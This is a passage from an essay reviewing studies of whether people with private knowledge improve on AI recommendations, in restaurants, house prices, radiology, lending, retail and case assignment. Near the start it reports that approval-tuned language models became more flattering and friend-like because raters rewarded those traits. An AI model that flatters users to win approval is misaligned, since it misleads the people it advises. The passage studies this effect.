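In PRISM-X, the first replies of both models tuned on such ratings averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model, and each extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57. Another language model scored the conversations on ten-point scales and rated the tuned models 0.5 points more flattering and 0.6 points more inclined to act like a friend. Participants rewarded both traits even after the researchers adjusted for length, though they rewarded specific, concrete content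 more than either.

The top reply in an approval-trained ranking may therefore be first partly because it is flattering, and someone who chooses a blunter reply could do better without any private knowledge. Someone may also reject a sound top reply because another is more flattering. PRISM and PRISM-X can't distinguish these cases, because they record what people liked within minutes of reading it, but not whether the advice worked. The stakes were also low, and about three in five of the PRISM conversations were about values or controversial subjects, where there may be no outcome to check.

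### Passing moods and private reasons

Some disagreement with a ranking comes from inconsistency in people's own judgments. In PRISM-X, participants both rated and ranked the four models at the end of each trial. They ranked their highest-rated model first in only 69 per cent of trials.

In the original PRISM data, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of these pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the exchanges were identical but the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the content gave no real basis for a preference in 57 per cent of these cases, and thought that the person had formed an opinion on the spot in 32 per cent. Because they selected these cases for being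 inconsistent, the percentages don't show how much of PRISM is noise.

A changed rating can also be sensible. Suppose someone asks for a restaurant on Monday and again on Friday, and gets the same suggestion both times. If a guest hurt an ankle on Thursday, the suggestion is worse on Friday. In a dataset that doesn't record the injury, the lower rating looks like a change of mood.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied choices that private facts could affect much less. Their 404 participants decided which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and saw some of the same pairs again over several sessions. Although participants could see everything known about the patients, they departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

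These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement in PRISM could be inconsistency. Let a be the share of pairs in which the pooled ranking matches a person's usual preference, and e the share in which the person departs from that preference for reasons unrelated to the ranking. Then

observed agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

The observed agreement in Chen and colleagues' study was 65.8 per cent. If chat ratings are as unstable as the kidney choices, they depart from people's usual preferences between 6 and 20 per cent of the time. The ranking would then match those preferences in 68 per cent of pairs at the lower rate and 76 per cent at the higher, and would still contradict them in about a quarter to a third of pairs.

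Some of those pairs may be explained by private circumstances, lasting tastes that six conversations can't reveal, or merits that most people would recognise but the pooled model misses. Chen and colleagues found that the weight people gave most features varied at least as much across one person's conversations as between people. What someone wants from a reply therefore seems to depend on the occasion at least as much as on lasting taste. But an assistant can see part of the occasion in the request. For example, people rewarded length more when they had written a long message themselves.

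The agreement figures can't show how much private facts matter. Suppose a pooled ranking would be right in 70 per cent of pairs if nobody had private facts, but such facts reverse which option is better in one pair in ten. Agreement would fall to 66 per cent. A slightly weaker ranking would give the same figure for people with no relevant private facts. A record of past tastes would add little in either case. The small gains from personal data are therefore evidence about people's lasting tastes, and private facts could still be worth a great deal or almost nothing.

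PRISM may record some private reasons, because participants could write freely about each conversation. Chen and colleagues searched those comments for remarks about length, detail, formatting and refusals, but not for facts about the person's situation. Even a thorough search would find only the reasons people thought to mention. A direct test requires an experiment in which researchers control which facts the person has but the system lacks.

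## Experiments that give people information the AI lacks

Researchers can withhold information from an AI and show it to some participants. Most experiments of this kind ask participants for predictions, such as the price of a house, because researchers can check those against known answers. Few ask participants to choose among proposals. But adjusting an AI's estimate poses much the same problem as choosing, because people must decide how far to depart from the AI's answer based on information the AI lacks.

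### A photograph withheld from the AI

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, asked people recruited online to estimate the asking prices of 15 detached houses. Their AI was a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It was trained on about 12,400 other houses and used only the street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. One group saw the same facts as the AI, and another also saw a photograph of the outside of each house. Everyone made an estimate alone, then saw the AI's estimate and adjusted it. The analysis covered 53 people without the photo and 48 with it.

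| Average error | Without the photo | With the photo |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| People adjusting the AI's estimate | $160,095 | $148,009 |

People who adjusted the AI's estimate with the photo beat the AI by $15,071, or about 9 per cent. Those who adjusted it without the photo beat the AI by $2,985, which could easily be chance. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so both groups had similarly good general judgement, and the photo explains the difference between them.

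The photo reduced people's error by $50,772 when they worked alone but by only $12,086 when they also had the AI's estimate. This is probably partly because the photo overlapped with the AI's data. A photo of a large house on an upscale street suggests a high price, but the AI already had the size and the street.

Hemmer and colleagues also calculated how much people could have gained by always using whichever estimate was closer, their own or the AI's. In the photo group, this would have reduced the AI's average error by $61,970. Participants achieved $27,860 of that reduction, or 45 per cent, on houses where their own estimate was closer. Without the photo, they achieved 34 per cent of a smaller possible gain, $42,995. So having extra information didn't lead people to dismiss the AI.

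The 45 per cent leaves out what participants lost elsewhere. Some of their final estimates were worse than the AI's, and a few were better than both of the original estimates. On balance, these cost an average of $12,789, so the net improvement was 24 per cent of the possible gain. The possible gain overstates what participants could realistically achieve, because nobody could know in advance which estimate was closer. Any two imperfect sets of estimates will be wrong about different houses, so even the group without the photo could have gained $42,995.

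The photo was private only because the researchers withheld it from the AI. Current models can read photographs, so the experiment shows how people use information the AI lacks, but it doesn't show that AIs will continue to lack this particular information. The participants weren't professional valuers, and the experiment used only 15 houses, so a different selection might have given a different result.

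People can also improve on an AI without any private information. In a second experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, 144 people and an AI classified the same 15 distorted pictures of things such as aeroplanes and dogs. The AI alone got 4 wrong (26.7 per cent), people alone got about 30 per cent wrong, and people who saw the AI's answers got 24.7 per cent wrong. The researchers then trained another AI to do well on pictures that people find difficult. It also got 4 wrong, but with its help people's error rate fell to 14.6 per cent. The gain came from people and the AI having different abilities, so a study of private information needs a comparison group without that information, as the house experiment had.

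### The same weight every time

In the house experiment, people sometimes moved away from a good AI estimate without a good reason. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) propose that people do this because they average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they know something useful about the case.

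Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 lunchboxes and 100 umbrellas. The shopkeeper knows that a nearby school has just told its pupils to bring lunchboxes, but knows nothing special about umbrellas. Working alone, the shopkeeper would forecast 150 lunchboxes and 110 umbrellas. The school's request adds 40 lunchbox sales, so the shop actually sells 140 lunchboxes and 100 umbrellas. Averaging the two forecasts gives 125 and 105, which makes too little use of what the shopkeeper knows about lunchboxes and adds an error to the umbrella forecast. The right weight on the shopkeeper's forecast was 80 per cent for lunchboxes and zero for umbrellas, so no single weight could have been right for both.

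Balakrishnan and colleagues tested whether people give an algorithm's predictions a constant weight, by asking them to predict demand for 20 products with those predictions available. Participants tended to do so, which increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable, and not closely enough when it wasn't.

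In a second experiment, the researchers showed participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This reduced prediction error by 25 per cent, probably because people can better judge whether they know something new when they can see the algorithm's inputs. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging and to use their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction. This reduced error by 34 per cent.

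The shopkeeper would then start from 100 each time, add 40 lunchboxes and leave the umbrellas at 100. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends a similar approach for systems that use people's judgements as an input. It compares asking people for a complete forecast with asking how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for what only they know. Using simplified models, it proves that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors, because a complete forecast also includes their mistakes about everything the algorithm already handles well.

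A chooser can't average two restaurants, but can still pick the wrong one by always giving the AI's scores and their own judgement the same fixed weights. Suppose the AI scores its top pick 20 points above the bistro, but the organiser knows a fact that makes the top pick 30 points worse, so the bistro is better by 10. If the organiser averages the AI's 20-point lead for the top pick with their own 10-point lead for the bistro, the top pick still leads by 5 and the organiser wrongly stays with it. On another night, the top pick leads by 4 and the organiser has only an unfounded feeling that the bistro is 10 points better. The average favours the bistro by 3, so the organiser switches and loses 4 points.

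Adjusting only for a specific private fact avoids both mistakes. But applied strictly, this rule would also exclude knowledge that people can't put into words, such as the tenant's sense that a formal letter would offend the landlord. The tenant could still ask whether that sense comes from something the assistant has never had access to, such as six years of doorstep conversations.

Showing people what the system considered may also be harder with a general assistant than with a forecasting algorithm, which has a fixed list of inputs. An assistant's account of why it chose a restaurant may be incomplete or wrong. The assistant can more reliably show which messages, documents and search results it received, and the organiser could check whether any of them mention the injury.

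### Radiologists with and without patient histories

The participants in the house experiment were amateurs. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. They saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

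The AI had learned from about 224,000 chest X-rays and received only the image. A patient's history can change what an image means. A cloudy patch on the lung is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without one.

For each patient, the radiologists gave the probability of various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists, who had seen both the X-ray and the history. The main analysis covered two broad groups of conditions.

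Having the history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0 per cent. Having the AI's predictions moved their answers 18 per cent closer to the AI's but did not significantly change their average error. The specialists also had the histories, which may have favoured radiologists who had them, although the main results held under several other definitions of the correct answer.

The predictions didn't help, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a patient with a condition receives a higher score than one without it, which was 0.85 for the AI. Combining its prediction with a radiologist's judgement in the best way would have raised this to 0.88. So the radiologists knew something that the AI's predictions didn't reflect, although this could include details of the X-ray as well as the patient's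 history.

Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when the prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who were already confident that a condition was absent less accurate. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

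### How evidence gets counted twice

Agarwal and colleagues used the radiologists' answers with and without the AI to estimate how they combined the two sources. Their model uses odds, which compare the probability that a condition is present with the probability that it is absent. On a logarithmic scale, independent pieces of evidence add up:

log odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds without the AI).

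A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to what the reasoner already knows. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight (b = 0.26, d = 0.88) and treated it as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

Giving the AI too little weight does no harm by itself. The radiologist still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, so any decision that changes as a result improves. But neglecting the overlap can move the radiologist in the wrong direction.

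Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40 per cent, while the AI puts it at 30 per cent. On its own, the AI's figure is evidence for the condition because it is well above 10 per cent. But if the AI responded to the same shadow, and less strongly than the radiologist did, its figure may be a reason to go below 40 per cent. A radiologist who ignores this overlap counts the shadow twice. With the estimated weights, the log odds are 0.26 × 1.35 − 0.88 × 0.41, or about −0.01, so the probability rises to about 50 per cent. With full weight on both sources, it would rise to 72 per cent. In a case like this, urging the radiologist to trust the AI more would increase the error.

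To see how much this matters, the researchers compared the AI's evidence on its own with what it added to the radiologists' knowledge. They report how the AI's predictions changed the radiologists' error, and they estimate the change for a perfect reasoner. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of cases | Radiologists | Perfect reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
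| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by the share of cases, the radiologists' gains and losses almost cancel out. A perfect reasoner would have reduced the average error of 0.22 by about 0.08, or roughly a third.

These results are experimental evidence for the double-counting that Amin and colleagues described mathematically. They may also help explain why the radiologists gained from the history but not from the AI. A persistent cough is new information to someone who has only seen an X-ray, while much of the AI's prediction comes from an image the radiologist has already studied. Familiarity could matter too. Radiologists routinely use patient histories, but about 40 per cent of the participants had never used an AI tool for radiology.

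### Dividing cases between people and the AI

Because the radiologists combined the evidence badly, Agarwal and colleagues recommend that the AI decide most cases where it is confident and that radiologists decide most of the others without seeing its prediction. They would have radiologists decide only a few cases after seeing the prediction.

The best division of cases between the AI and radiologists depends on the cost of missing a condition. The researchers calculated it for one group of conditions, using a cost of $10 for a radiologist to read an X-ray. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in 51 per cent of cases, mostly without the AI's help. If radiologists combined evidence perfectly, the AI would still decide 21 per cent of cases alone when a missed case cost $10,000, but radiologists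 would read the rest with its predictions in front of them.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) makes a slightly different recommendation. It also favours automating the cases where the AI is confident, but would show people the AI's prediction in the uncertain ones. They find that showing it adds a negligible benefit, so the two recommendations differ little in practice. They also find that people give the AI too little weight mainly because they are overconfident in their own information, and less because they underestimate the AI.

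Dividing cases by the AI's confidence could work badly for choices that depend on a private fact. An assistant that hasn't heard about the crutches will be as confident about the upstairs restaurant tonight as on any other night. If it decided every case it was confident about, it would overrule the organiser on the night the organiser's knowledge mattered most. This seems less of a problem in the radiology data. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it was more accurate on average than radiologists who had its help, so their private information probably justified overriding few of those predictions.

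A system for choosing restaurants would also need to let the person take over when they know something relevant. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their recommendation applies to generative AI. Their algorithm gave a probability for each condition, but a generative assistant can propose new options and respond to what a person tells it.

### Choosing from a set the AI has narrowed

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest of these experiments to a menu. Its 1,600 participants played a game about a wildfire in a forest of 100 squares. On each turn, the player puts out the fire in one burning square. The fire can then spread to neighbouring squares, more easily where there are more trees. The score is the number of healthy squares left when the fire ends.

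An AI trained on 150,000 games scored each burning square by how useful it would be to put out next. The system rescaled these scores so that the best square had 1 and the worst had 0, then added a small random boost to every score except the best. Players could choose only from the squares whose scores were within ε of the best. They usually had only the AI's top pick when ε was close to zero, and could choose any burning square when it was 1.

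The participants played 16,000 games with different values of ε. Those who could choose any burning square did much worse than the AI. Players did best when ε was about 0.1, scoring 29.65 per cent better than people choosing freely and 2.31 per cent better than the AI alone. These percentages refer approximately to the number of squares lost, so if the AI lost 50 squares, these players would lose about one fewer.

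The difference from the AI was statistically significant, but the researchers tried about 40 values of ε and reported the best, which tends to exaggerate a small gain. Players beat the AI at several values, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The researchers tested the method on only one simple game.

The paper's mathematical model allows for private information, such as what a doctor learns by talking to a patient, but the players in the experiment had none, because the AI received the same state of the game that they saw. The improvement must have come from the players' judgement about squares that the AI scored almost equally.

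Narrowing the choices also prevented the worst mistakes. As the earlier calculation showed, ignoring a ranking does little harm when the options are almost tied but can do a lot of harm when they are far apart. The system removed the options that were far behind, so players didn't need to know how large the gap was. Players also never saw the AI's scores, so they couldn't give the scores the wrong weight.

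The same method could remove the option that someone with a private fact needs. In the restaurant example, the upstairs restaurant scores 80, the bistro 76 and the quiet restaurant 70. Rescaling turns these into 1, 0.6 and 0, so with ε at 0.1 the organiser would see only the upstairs restaurant. If the assistant had also considered a restaurant that scored 20, the bistro's rescaled score would be 0.93, and it would stay on the menu. Whether the organiser can use the private fact would therefore depend on the worst restaurant's score.

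A wider set makes sense for people who often know something important that the AI doesn't. Straitouri and colleagues find the best width with a method that tries different values of ε and gradually concentrates on those that work well. The method needs a measured outcome for each attempt, and one of their demonstrations allowed for 30,000 games. A restaurant assistant rarely learns how the dinner went, but it can start with a narrow menu if the chooser can easily ask for more options, which the players in the wildfire game couldn't do.

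### From having a fact to using it well

Private information improved people's judgements in the house and radiology experiments, but it didn't ensure that they also made good use of the AI. The photo group reduced its error from $200,510 to $148,009 after seeing the AI's estimates, while the radiologists gained nothing on average from the AI's predictions. The instructions may explain part of this difference. Hemmer and colleagues asked people to adjust the AI's estimate, so people started from its answer, whereas the radiologists gave their own probability with the AI's displayed beside it. Balakrishnan and colleagues also found that the best approach was to start from the algorithm's answer and depart from it only because of private information.

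This comparison is only suggestive. The house participants were amateurs working with an AI that was much more accurate than they were, so almost any move towards its estimates would have helped them. The radiologists were experts with strong views. A test of the explanation would give the same people the same information and change only whether they start from the AI's answer.

The results may also overstate how much private knowledge helps in everyday choices. Hemmer and colleagues put the photo on the screen, and Agarwal and colleagues displayed the patient's history beside the X-ray, so participants didn't have to remember the information or realise that the AI lacked it. The organiser of a dinner has to think of the crutches while looking at a list of restaurants, and people who override a system at work have to notice for themselves that a case is unusual.

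## Field evidence from lending, retail and small business

Field studies usually use profits to measure how well people apply what they know in real decisions. In the study closest to choosing from a menu, small business owners in Kenya received suggestions from a language model and decided which to carry out.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) built an adviser on GPT-4, an approval-trained model from OpenAI. Business owners sent it questions over WhatsApp. The researchers instructed it to reply with three to five practical suggestions for a Kenyan business with little money, and owners could type a suggestion's number to learn more about it.

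The trial ran in 2023 with 640 owners, whose businesses included poultry farms, clothes shops and food stalls. The researchers randomly gave 322 of them the adviser and sent the other 318 links to business training guides, which almost nobody seems to have used. All the owners reported their revenue and profit three times beforehand and up to four times in the two months afterwards.

On average, the adviser made no clear difference. The researchers had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses were already doing well with those whose weren't. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser made owners in the lower half nearly 10 per cent worse off, while owners in the upper half may have gained more than 15 per cent. After a correction for running several tests, the evidence is stronger for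 the loss (p = 0.02) than for the gain (p = 0.09).

The two halves used the adviser in much the same way. The typical owner in each sent eight or nine messages and received 15 suggestions. Two programs, one trained to tell the halves apart by their questions and the other by the adviser's answers, did no better than guessing. Both halves also acted on the advice. Words from the adviser's answers tended to appear later in owners' descriptions of changes to their businesses, even after the researchers accounted for the words in the owners' own questions.

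The difference seems to come from which suggestions they carried out. In the lower half, 41 per cent of owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising among their recent changes, and the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. In the upper half, the adviser didn't increase such mentions. Those owners used unusual words, such as "headphones" and "detergent", about a fifth more often, which suggests more specific changes. One began renting out gaming accessories in a cyber café, and another found a way to get power during blackouts.

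Otis and colleagues conclude that the weaker businesses chose generic advice that cut their prices or raised their costs without bringing in enough customers. But discounts and advertising can't be bad for business in general, because among owners without the adviser, 55 per cent of the stronger half mentioned them, compared with 41 per cent of the weaker half. The adviser brought the weaker businesses roughly level with the stronger ones on this measure. Counting words can't show whether the discounts were wrong for these businesses or the owners handled them badly.

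The trial also had no top AI pick to compare with the owners' choices. The adviser numbered its suggestions, but the researchers hadn't asked it to rank them, and no group of owners just carried out the first one. The results suggest that outcomes can depend heavily on which proposals people act on, but they don't show whether the owners chose better than the AI would have.

### Local knowledge or business skill

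Owners in the upper half may have chosen better because they knew more about their customers and neighbourhoods, or because they were better at business. Otis and colleagues published one full conversation from each half, and the two show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart.

The owner from the lower half sold milk. A supplier had raised its prices, the owner had too, and some customers had left. When the owner later asked what else to stock, the adviser suggested tea and coffee, cereal, bread, sweeteners or other dairy products. The owner chose dairy products, but later reported finding no reliable supplier and not knowing why customers disliked the new products. Yoghurt failed too, and the owner then asked about milk-based snacks.

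The owner from the upper half ran a fast-food stall beside a terminus for matatus, the minibuses many Kenyans ride. The adviser suggested unusual dishes, better service and hygiene, a loyalty scheme and community events. The owner objected that unusual dishes would cost more to make and push prices beyond what low- and middle-income customers would pay. Later, when the adviser recommended asking customers about a new menu, the owner pointed out that many of them were passengers passing through, so their opinions might be a poor guide.

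Both owners were what Hayek called the "man on the spot", but the milk seller didn't know what local customers wanted or who could supply it. The stall owner knew something about customers' incomes and reasoned well about how higher costs would raise prices and lose sales. The objection needed both that local knowledge and general business sense. Neither conversation includes the business's later profits, so the stall owner's better questions may not have led to better results.

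The results for the whole sample suggest that knowing local facts isn't enough to choose well, because the weaker businesses didn't gain even though their owners also knew a great deal that the adviser didn't. The adviser learned about each business only from the owner's messages, and the average question was about 14 words long. The stronger owners may have been better at seeing what a local fact meant for each suggestion, or may have had more money to carry out the good ones. Otis and colleagues say they don't know whether weaker owners could learn to choose better or whether the losses reflect deeper differences in skill.

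A further trial could ask experienced business people who had never seen the shop to choose from the same suggestions. If they chose as well as the successful owners, skill would be a better explanation than private knowledge. Repeating the trial with a current model would also be useful, because a more capable model might make fewer harmful suggestions, leaving owners less to lose by choosing badly.

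### Loan officers who can change the AI's terms

Most other field evidence comes from people who override predictive systems at work. These systems learn from results such as repayments and sales rather than from raters' approval, and they usually give one recommendation instead of several. A person can't beat them just by correcting for raters' fondness for long or flattering answers, so in that respect they are a stricter test of what people know.

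Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender. From 2021 to mid-2023, the lender's AI decided every application. The lender then brought back loan officers, partly because a new interest-rate cap limited how much extra it could charge risky borrowers, and partly because it wanted to reach a wider range of businesses.

The AI now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned officer talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The loans made an average profit of 13,153 yuan, about 9 per cent more than the estimated 12,109 yuan they would have made on the AI's terms. But the officers' changes made about 43 per cent of the loans less profitable.

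The officers recorded their reasons, so the researchers could look for soft information. One borrower's debts had risen for two years, which could look like a warning sign in the data, but the officer explained that the money had paid for renovating the family home and that the work was finished. Another officer wrote that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business.

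The table shows how much more or less profit the officers added per 100,000 yuan lent when a loan had a given feature. Across all loans, they added about 210 yuan on average.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted family support | 12.7% | +460 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +440 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25.3% | +370 |
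| Officer discussed the business's prospects | 14.1% | +220 |
| A client or acquaintance had referred the borrower | 34.3% | +220 |
| Officer approved it at a peak hour | 25.6% | −230 |
| Officer approved it close to a holiday | 5.0% | −380 |
| Officer asked for data the AI had already used | 17.6% | −480 |
| Customer staff worked in a remote area | 12.6% | −600 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −700 |
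| Officer and borrower shared a hometown | 5.0% | −1,000 |
| Borrower also had loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1,470 |

These differences are small compared with the variation between loans (a standard deviation of about 6,160 yuan). When the researchers analysed all the features together, the results for business prospects and requests for data were no longer clearly different from zero.

Chen and colleagues read the lower rows as signs of tiredness, weak supervision, pressure to approve loans, favouritism and distrust of the AI. The hometown result is the most relevant to private knowledge, because officers from the borrower's hometown may well know more about the borrower, yet they added less to profit than other officers did. Xu's model of a chooser with other interests allows for this, because a wish to help someone can outweigh useful knowledge.

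Incentives also changed how officers used what they knew. In July 2024, the company began to judge officers on defaults as well as on the number of loans they approved. Notes about family support and business prospects were then associated with larger gains, and the losses from hometown ties shrank. But the losses linked to tiredness, distrust of the AI and being behind colleagues grew.

### What the loan records leave out

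The lending results are associations, because nobody assigned soft information to officers at random. For instance, officers may write longer notes when they depart further from the AI's terms, and a larger loan can earn more profit whether or not the note contains anything useful.

The records also include only approved loans, because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping rejected applications. Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the comparison, because the missing applications are ones that both the AI and the officer rejected. The company told them that officers rarely refuse a loan the AI has recommended. But when an officer hears something worrying and refuses, the data include neither the decision nor the reason. The surviving notes are mostly about why a borrower is safer than the figures indicate, so the study provides little evidence about soft information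 that exposes a hidden risk.

The average gain of 9 per cent depends on an estimate of what the AI's decisions would have earned. The AI recommended refusing about 61 per cent of the loans in the study. The researchers assumed that the company would have lent that money to other people at its average interest rate, and that these people would have defaulted at the same rate as the original borrowers. If the original borrowers were riskier than others, as the AI predicted, the estimate is too low.

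The officers also approved larger loans, with an average limit of 161,846 yuan compared with the AI's 126,947, and charged lower interest. The researchers found that loan size accounted for most of the difference in profit. The company almost always recovers the money it lends, partly through tactics such as contacting borrowers' relatives, so lending more tends to raise profit even if the officer has learned nothing about the borrower. The average gain is therefore weak evidence that officers knew something the AI didn't. The higher contributions on loans with specific soft information are better evidence, though they could partly reflect loan size too.

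### New products and old ones

Retailers have run experiments that avoid some of these problems by deciding at random whose choice takes effect. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a seller of replacement car parts. A data-driven tool chose products to remove from particular stores, and the company's merchants could overrule it and keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the company followed the tool in about 15 per cent of the relevant stores, chosen at random, and followed the merchants in the rest.

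The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it for mature and declining products. A tool that learns from past sales has little data on a new product, so a merchant who knows why demand is rising can add information the tool lacks. For an old product, the sales history probably contains most of what the merchant knows.

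Choi, Forker and colleagues describe a similar pattern in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. Managers at a car-parts retailer overrode 48 per cent of a model's recommendations about which parts to stock in one product category. They probably shouldn't have done so in 38 per cent of all decisions, so only about one override in five was justified. Their judgement did improve decisions about new products and products with volatile demand.

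The managers did worse when other people's interests conflicted with the best decision. Some stores belonged to independent owners, who were more careful with cash and suspected that the model was a ploy to sell them stock. At these stores, 37 per cent of managers' overrides reduced the stock, compared with 7 per cent at the company's own stores. Managers often left out parts that would probably have sold.

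### Blocking overrides at an online shop

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, a large European fashion retailer where three of the four authors worked. An algorithm sets Zalando's discounts, and category managers can replace them with deeper ones. A manager may specialise in one area, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and can notice a change in fashion before it shows up in sales. But managers apply the same discount in every country, while the algorithm adjusts for differences in demand between countries.

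In the first experiment, which covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, the company blocked a random subset of overrides that it expected to do badly. Blocking raised profits, and it helped most where the company had expected the override to do worst. In the second experiment, which covered 650,000 products in eight countries, the company blocked overrides of every kind. This reduced revenue and made no significant difference to profit overall, but blocking the overrides that the company had expected to do well lowered profit.

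The company made these predictions by comparing its profit margin forecasts at the algorithm's price and at the manager's price. The difference corresponds to the ranking gap in the earlier calculation, and overrides did better when it was smaller. A company can therefore screen out many bad overrides without knowing what its managers know. But this screen could also block an override by a manager who has spotted a sudden change in fashion, because the forecast won't include that change.

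The second experiment suggests that the overrides had little effect on total profit. Some raised profit and others lowered it, and the company could partly predict which would do so, so allowing overrides selectively was better than allowing all of them or none.

### Assigning cases in Peru

Private knowledge can also be about which person suits which job. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts must prepare cases against companies before a deadline. Managers had always assigned the cases. In a trial with 1,405 cases and 95 analysts, managers assigned cases to some analysts, and an algorithm assigned cases to the others based on each case's complexity, its deadline and how long each stage should take.

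Analysts with managers' assignments completed about 40 per cent of their cases on time. The algorithm's assignments lowered that share by about 5 percentage points. Managers had been giving the complex cases to experienced analysts, and they knew from daily contact who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure. The algorithm had none of this information, and the agency used it to draw up some of the case lists for future hires nobody could identify yet.

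The researchers also added suggested completion dates to a random selection of cases. The dates raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points, mostly among cases that managers had assigned. A computer-generated schedule therefore helped the agency as long as managers still matched cases to people. Neither change affected the fines or how often companies appealed, so the extra cases don't seem to have lowered quality.

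The trial replaced the managers' judgement altogether, so it doesn't show what would happen if managers could edit the algorithm's list. The algorithm also evened out workloads, which may account for part of the loss. Some of what the managers knew, such as each analyst's experience, was private only because the agency hadn't given it to the algorithm.

### An audit for private knowledge

None of these studies could observe which facts people used. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to find out from past records whether people knew something that an algorithm didn't. The method uses cases that are identical in all the data the algorithm had, so no analysis of those data could tell them apart. If people's judgements still predict which case turned out well, those people must have used other information.

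Suppose a lender has records of 40 borrowers in 20 pairs, and the AI has identical data about both borrowers in each pair. The AI forecasts that all 40 will repay on time. A loan officer who has talked to the borrowers also makes a forecast for each one. The audit swaps the officer's two forecasts within a pair and checks whether the swap would have made the forecasts more or less accurate.

| Officer's forecasts for the pair | Number of pairs | Effect of swapping them |
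|---|---|---|
| One late and one on time, both correct | 7 | Adds two errors |
| One late and one on time, both wrong | 1 | Removes two errors |
| The same forecast for both borrowers | 12 | None |

If the officer knew nothing beyond the AI's data, a swap would be as likely to help as to harm. The officer was right in seven of the eight pairs where swapping matters. The chance of doing at least that well by luck is 9 in 256, or about 3.5 per cent, so the officer probably knew something that wasn't in the AI's data.

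The officer can pass this audit and still be a worse forecaster than the AI. Suppose 10 of the 40 borrowers repay late, so the AI is right about 30 of them, or 75 per cent. Eight of the late payers are in the first eight pairs and two are in the other twelve. In six of those twelve pairs, the officer wrongly expects both borrowers to be late, which makes 12 errors. In the other six, the officer expects everyone to pay on time and misses the two who don't. The pair that the officer got the wrong way round adds two more errors, for a total of 16. The officer is therefore right about only 24 borrowers, or 60 per cent.

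The lender would do best to use both the officer and the AI, following the officer when the officer distinguishes between two borrowers who look the same to the AI, and following the AI otherwise. That would leave four errors out of 40, an accuracy of 90 per cent. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) develops a general method on this principle and proves that it improves on any practical algorithm that lacks the person's information. It also finds that people can improve predictions in certain kinds of case that can be identified in advance, even where the algorithm is better on average.

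The original audit used records of 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors decided whom to admit and were right for 55 per cent of patients. A standard risk score based on nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, can guide the same decision. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right for 60 per cent of patients and would have caught nearly as many of the serious cases as the doctors did.

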